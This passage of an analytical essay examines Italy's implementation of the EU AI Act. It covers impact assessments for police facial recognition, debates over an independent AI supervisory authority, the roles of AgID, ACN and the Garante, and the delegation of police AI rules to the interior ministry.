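The draft gave the Garante the least influence over live matching, where speed matters most. If the Garante is notified only afterwards, it can't prevent the police from stopping someone because of a match. Prior consultation has practical value, since the Garante rejected SARI Real Time in 2021 before the police had put it into operation. The coalition was right to ask for prior consultation in both cases.

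Its complaint about the missing FRIA is also correct, as the draft seems to have imposed only the FRIA that Article 5 already made compulsory. But the gap is mostly temporary. The AI Act binds Italian police whether or not an Italian decree repeats it, and Article 27 will require a FRIA for retrospective facial recognition once the transition periods end, because the technology is high-risk and the police are a public body. Data protection law for the police also continues to apply to live identification, so they must do a DPIA where the risk is high, even though the draft didn't mention one.

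The coalition read more into Article 27 than it contains. It argued that a single assessment before launch conflicts with the article's logic of continuous risk management, but the article applies to first use and lets the deployer decide whether an update is needed. The coalition also said that only a FRIA examines whether an interference with rights is proportionate. The required contents of a FRIA don't expressly include a proportionality test, although a conscientious police force would need one to judge the harm. Adding a FRIA for the march would make police consider protesters who might stay at home next time, but it wouldn't require them to show that the search was justified.

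The coalition's more practical objection to the shared DPIA was that police might copy an old assessment for each new system without examining it. A system tested at stadium gates, with good lighting and people facing the camera, may perform much worse at a march after dark. If Parliament kept the option, the coalition wanted police to document beforehand why the old DPIA was still adequate.

The August compromise lowered the stakes by limiting retrospective recognition to existing suspects. Vinciguerra also reports a stronger role for the Garante. Neither change shows that the final decree requires both assessments.

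### Duplication and paperwork

Industry groups pressed the EU to remove or replace the FRIA. The FRIA does overlap with the DPIA. In the example of the march, both documents would describe the system, the people it films and many of the same safeguards. The omnibus addresses this by letting deployers refer to the relevant parts of a DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. EDRi accepts this where the DPIA actually covers the point, but fears that some deployers will cite the DPIA and skip the rest. The new wording doesn't allow that, since a deployer may borrow from a DPIA only "when conducting" a FRIA. Detecting a breach will depend on how closely the authority reads what it receives.

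The more serious objection is that organisations will be assessing themselves. An office that has already paid for a system has little reason to conclude that it shouldn't use it. Novelli (2024), in *L'Artificial Intelligence Act Europeo*, lists the assessment's vagueness as one of three problems in applying the law. Vague questions make it easier to write bland answers. The EU's AI Office is to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The questionnaire could make the answers more specific or turn the assessment into form-filling. The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, and EDRi expects that to lower the quality of FRIAs.

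The March 2024 proposals only partly resolve this objection, because they too begin with self-assessment. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the audits, of which the three groups described two kinds. An independent third party would examine only the system's outputs, while an auditor hired by the organisation could also look inside the system but would depend on its client for payment. Huyskes's company, Immanence, faces that conflict of interest. An authority with the power to demand documents could combine independence with full access if it had enough technical staff.

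The coalition also asked for the Garante to report to Parliament each year on police use of both live and retrospective identification. The report would give the error rate, the crimes for which police had used the technology, and an assessment of the effect on human rights. The coalition wanted the Garante to have the power to obtain the necessary data, which AgID and ACN already process for reports to the EU institutions. Parliament would then know how often police had recorded a system flagging the wrong person, which a FRIA can only predict.

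## Who should supervise AI in Italy, and what independence requires

In Italy, the market surveillance authority that receives these assessments will often be ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, whose head the prime minister appoints. Privacy Network and its allies wanted an authority that takes no direction from the government, and argued that the AI Act requires one. They had good reasons to want this independence, but the Act probably requires it only in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes.

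### The authority proposed in March 2024

In March 2024, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Hermes Center proposed that Italy create a single new authority for AI. The authority would supervise systems on the market, monitor the bodies that certify them, and work with the government on industrial policy. The proposal lists no individual authors and gives Giovanni Maggi, not Huyskes, as Privacy Network's contact, so it is evidence of the organisation's view and only indirectly of hers.

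The groups gave three reasons. The first was accountability, because a body with one job is easier to hold responsible than one with many other duties. The second was expertise. AI raises questions of ethics, safety and economics that go beyond any existing authority's field, and AgID, the digital agency, was already busy with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet. The third was public participation, which the groups found missing from Italy's AI strategy. They thought a new body could adapt more easily than one with settled procedures.

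The groups cited Spain, the first European country to plan a dedicated AI agency. Spain's agency belongs to a ministry, so it is a precedent for a specialised body but not an independent one. Spain is also a mixed example on participation, since the groups mentioned that Spanish organisations had written an open letter asking for a larger role.

The groups wanted an authority that did not answer to any minister and whose board was appointed through a transparent parliamentary procedure, possibly with public participation. They wanted the board to reflect Italian society in gender, ethnicity, cultural background and age, and the staff to include social scientists as well as engineers and lawyers. They also wanted the authority to have enough money to pay qualified people and regularly study the state of AI in Italy, though they gave no figure.

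The groups modelled the length of members' terms on ANAC, the anti-corruption authority. Its members serve six years and cannot serve again, while a parliament normally lasts five. A member who takes office just after an election stays for about a year after the next one. The ban on a second term probably protects independence more than the extra year does, because members have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them. Neither rule stops one majority from choosing the whole board if all the seats fall vacant together. Replacing members in different years would have prevented that, but the groups didn't propose it. ANAC is also a poor model for parliamentary appointment, since the cabinet chooses its members and parliamentary committees can only approve or reject them.

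### From one authority to two

The government's bill gave the supervision of AI to AgID and ACN. At the Senate hearings on the bill, the coalition asked for a new independent body as notifying authority and AGCM, the competition authority, as market surveillance authority, according to the January 2025 addendum by Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Hermes Center. This request differed from the March plan.

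This is hard to reconcile with the March paper, in which the groups warned that dividing AI supervision among several bodies would prevent a quick and consistent response. The coalition was now offering market surveillance, the larger job, which includes inspections and fines, to an existing authority with other duties, and leaving the new authority it had proposed to approve certifiers. In the addendum the groups read Article 70 of the AI Act as requiring at least two authorities, but the article lets a single body perform both functions.

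AGCM had practical advantages. It was already independent, and it had investigators and experience of fining large companies. The groups gave a weaker reason in the addendum, that AGCM already worked in the field of market surveillance. In EU product law, that term means checking that goods meet legal requirements, while AGCM mostly deals with cartels, dominant companies and unfair treatment of consumers.

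The addendum ends by calling for one new authority as the point of reference for AI governance and does not mention AGCM. Perhaps the coalition expected the new authority to coordinate AGCM's work, but a senator who wanted to adopt the coalition's position would still have had to choose between two versions of it.

### Whether Article 70 rules out AgID and ACN

The coalition argues that naming AgID and ACN as national authorities breaches the Act. Article 70 requires these authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The coalition takes independence to mean that they are free from the government's political direction and that the executive has no influence over the appointment of their members. It argues that AgID and ACN fail this test because they carry out government policy and the prime minister's office chooses their heads.

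The premise about the agencies is sound. The bill as the Senate passed it, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), puts the two agencies' directors on a coordination committee in the prime minister's office, along with the head of that office's digital department. A 2026 draft decree on the authorities' powers, *Schema di decreto legislativo* (Governo italiano), would let this committee give the agencies common direction on the guidelines they issue.

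The definition of independence is disputed. Article 70 mainly concerns how an authority uses its powers. It doesn't specify who may appoint the authority's head or expressly forbid a government from setting general policy. The EU's 2019 regulation on product checks uses almost the same words, and Italy relies partly on ministries to apply it. If a ministry is independent enough under that wording to decide whether a toy is safe, the wording can hardly exclude every government agency from checking AI.

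The coalition could reply that AI differs from toys because the government uses it to decide who receives benefits. When ACN inspects a ministry's software, one part of the executive is checking another, and the agency may hesitate to embarrass the people who appoint its head. This is a better argument than the addendum's appeal to the general principles of the legal order. It gives Parliament a reason to choose an independent authority, but it doesn't prove that Article 70 already required one.

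Article 74(8) makes the coalition's reading harder to defend. It covers high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. In these fields a state must assign market surveillance to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the independence conditions of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice. Under the directive, an authority must be completely independent, with its own staff and budget and members who take no instructions from anyone. If Article 70 already required all this of every authority, lawmakers would have had little reason to require it separately here. The directive's standard is therefore most likely compulsory only in the fields Article 74(8) lists.

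Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Hermes Center argue that a governmental agency doesn't meet the directive's requirements, even though the directive allows a government to appoint the members of a supervisory authority. They say that the directive still requires protection from the executive's influence once members are in office, and that agencies whose purpose is to carry out government policy don't have it.

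This answer is a correct reading of the directive, and it would disqualify AgID and ACN from supervising AI in policing or migration. It doesn't extend the directive to hiring software or medical devices. It also undermines part of the coalition's case, because the addendum counted the prime minister's power of appointment as one of two signs that the agencies were not independent. The argument now has to depend on the other sign, that the agencies follow government policy.

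### The Commission's opinion

The coalition also took a European Commission opinion on the Italian bill as support for an independent authority for the whole Act. Italy had notified the bill under a 2015 directive that lets the Commission examine draft national technical rules before a state adopts them. The Commission replied in early November 2024 with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. According to the addendum, which cites Senate committee records, the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities must be as independent as the Law Enforcement Directive requires.

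Legal scholars describe a narrower opinion. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, relies on a record of the Chamber of Deputies and identifies two contested provisions. One directed public bodies to prefer AI suppliers that process critical data in Italy, and the other required labels on AI-generated content. Burelli's list of further conflicts between the bill and the AI Act does not include the choice of AgID and ACN. Agrati (2025) points to the same two provisions and adds that the Commission warned of possible infringement proceedings if Italy ignored its objections.

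Both accounts may be right. The 2015 procedure covers technical rules, and the choice of an authority is not one, so the Commission may have mentioned independence in a comment outside its formal objections. The Senate's response fits this explanation. The Senate weakened the preference for data centres in Italy, so that public bodies "may" favour suppliers that use them but no longer have to, and it kept AgID and ACN as the authorities.

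Even if the addendum summarises the opinion accurately, the opinion only reminded Italy of a standard and did not find that the two agencies fail it. The obvious legal basis for the reminder is Article 74(8), which covers only certain fields. The opinion therefore better supports giving the Garante supervision of those fields than replacing both agencies.

The Commission does not appear to have brought proceedings over the choice since. Briotti (2026) reports in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* that when the cabinet first approved the implementing decrees in June 2026, government undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano said they resulted from constant dialogue with the EU. The government's description doesn't establish that the Commission endorsed AgID and ACN.

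### The other candidates

AgID's head, Mario Nobile, made a practical case for the agency. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Italy's approach to implementing EU's AI rulebook*, reports that AgID had been preparing since the Commission first presented the AI Act and had partnerships with nearly all of Italy's leading scientific universities. Nobile argued that nobody acquires such complex skills "overnight by hiring 50 people". He also wanted enforcement to be paired with an industrial strategy, so that Italy would develop AI rather than only buy it.

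The point about expertise is serious, because an independent authority without engineers has to believe what companies tell it. The industrial aim is more worrying, because AgID has to both promote AI and approve the bodies that certify it, and an agency that wants more Italian AI companies has a reason to make certification easy. But the three groups were in a poor position to object, because they wanted the authority they proposed to work with the government on industrial policy too.

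The Garante wanted to supervise AI itself. In Garante Privacy's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a* (2024), a letter sent less than two weeks after the European Parliament approved the Act, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, pointed to its independence and its experience with automated decisions. He argued that one authority would spare citizens and companies from dealing with two. He too warned against fragmentation, but concluded that an existing authority should take on all the supervision.

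This works well for systems that process personal data. A factory robot that injures a worker may process none, which supports the groups' view that the Garante should work alongside the new authority, not replace it. Stanzione made a more cautious legal argument than the coalition. He presented a wider role for the Garante as advisable, and claimed that the law reserved supervision for it only under Article 74(8). Even that slightly overstated the law, because the article also allows another body with equivalent independence.

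In August 2024 the Garante took note of the government's choice and focused on narrower requests. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024) asked for the Article 74(8) role, a seat on the coordination committee, and access to AgID and ACN files that raised data protection questions. Stanzione (2025), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, repeated these requests to the Chamber and said the Senate had not taken them up.

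Opposition senators came closest to the March plan. Their bill number 1245, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024), proposed a single authority for AI and for devices that record or stimulate brain activity, and gave it both the notifying and the supervisory work. In the addendum, the groups say that the senators adopted their proposals. The claim is credible because the senators' introduction, though it doesn't name the coalition, repeats some of the March paper's wording almost exactly, and the bill includes the groups' idea of a national register of algorithms.

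The senators also proposed a budget, which the groups had left open. The authority would start with 50 permanent staff and receive €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year from 2026. Digital service companies with a turnover above €50 million would fund it through a levy of 0.035% of their turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 million would pay €35,000 a year. The government's original bill, by contrast, had a clause against additional public spending.

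Basso and colleagues proposed a different appointment procedure from the March design. Candidates would answer a public call from the prime minister's office, a random draw would select the three board members, and the cabinet would formally appoint them for a single five-year term. A draw makes it hard for the government to pick a favourite, as long as it can't control who gets onto the list. But with only three seats, a draw could easily produce three people with similar backgrounds, and the term is a year shorter than the one the groups had taken from ANAC. In the addendum, the groups praised the procedure for keeping out the executive and didn't mention these differences.

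### What the law decided

Parliament kept the government's choice. Law 132/2025 makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the main market surveillance authority, with power to inspect systems and impose penalties. Financial supervisors, including the Bank of Italy, are responsible for AI in their own sectors. The 2026 draft decree gives the Garante the Article 74(8) role it had asked for, but no seat on the coordination committee.

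| Plan | Approves certifiers | Checks AI systems | Who chooses the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, March 2024 | New authority | New authority | Parliament |
| Coalition at the Senate hearings | New authority | AGCM | Speakers of the two chambers, for AGCM |
| Garante, March 2024 | Garante | Garante | Parliament |
| Bill 1245 | New authority | New authority | Random draw, then formal appointment by the cabinet |
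| Law 132/2025 and the 2026 draft | AgID | ACN, three financial supervisors and the Garante | The government, for AgID and ACN |

The Italian government's draft would fragment supervision more than anything the coalition had proposed. The Garante would supervise a police force's high-risk facial recognition, while ACN would supervise a lower-risk system in the same police station and would have to cooperate with the Garante on it. ACN would also check AI in products such as machinery jointly with other authorities.

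The division puts an independent authority in charge of the systems for which the Act most clearly requires one, including the police systems that Privacy Network has opposed for years. The largest gap is in welfare. Software that grants or withdraws benefits is high-risk but falls outside Article 74(8), so it would come under ACN. The Dutch benefits scandal that Huyskes cites involved this kind of system. The Garante could still intervene if an Italian office misused personal data. But if the office used the data lawfully and the harm came from automatic suspensions or slow appeals, people would depend mainly on ACN, which is under the government's direction.

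### Letting the interior ministry set the rules

Independent supervision is also less effective if the supervised body writes its own rules. In July 2026, the coalition Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali objected that this could happen with police AI because the power to write the rules was delegated in two steps. Law 132/2025 first authorised the government to write them. The Italian constitution permits this only if Parliament sets guiding principles, and the coalition cited a 2022 Constitutional Court ruling that these principles must be precise. The draft police decree then passed some of the power on to the interior minister.

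The minister would set the minimum reliability of live facial recognition, the threshold for a match, and the way police monitor the system for bias. A ministerial decree would also establish the database for retrospective searches. Since the ministry's public security department would be responsible for processing the data in those searches, the ministry would both use the system and decide how it worked.

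The coalition was right that these choices are more than technical details. In the earlier station example, a looser threshold that raised the error rate from 0.016% to 0.1% would increase false flags from 16 to 100 a day. The choice of database determines whose faces police can search for. Stanzione had also asked the Chamber in 2025 to make the criteria for the police rules more definite. His request supports the constitutional complaint, although only the Constitutional Court could settle it.

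The coalition wanted the law or the decree to fix the thresholds. But the same similarity score means different things in different software, and police may need to adjust the threshold after an update. It would be better for the decree to set the highest acceptable rate of false alerts, and for the ministry to choose a threshold that meets it in tests open to the Garante. This would be compatible with the coalition's request to Parliament for clearer criteria that bind the ministry.
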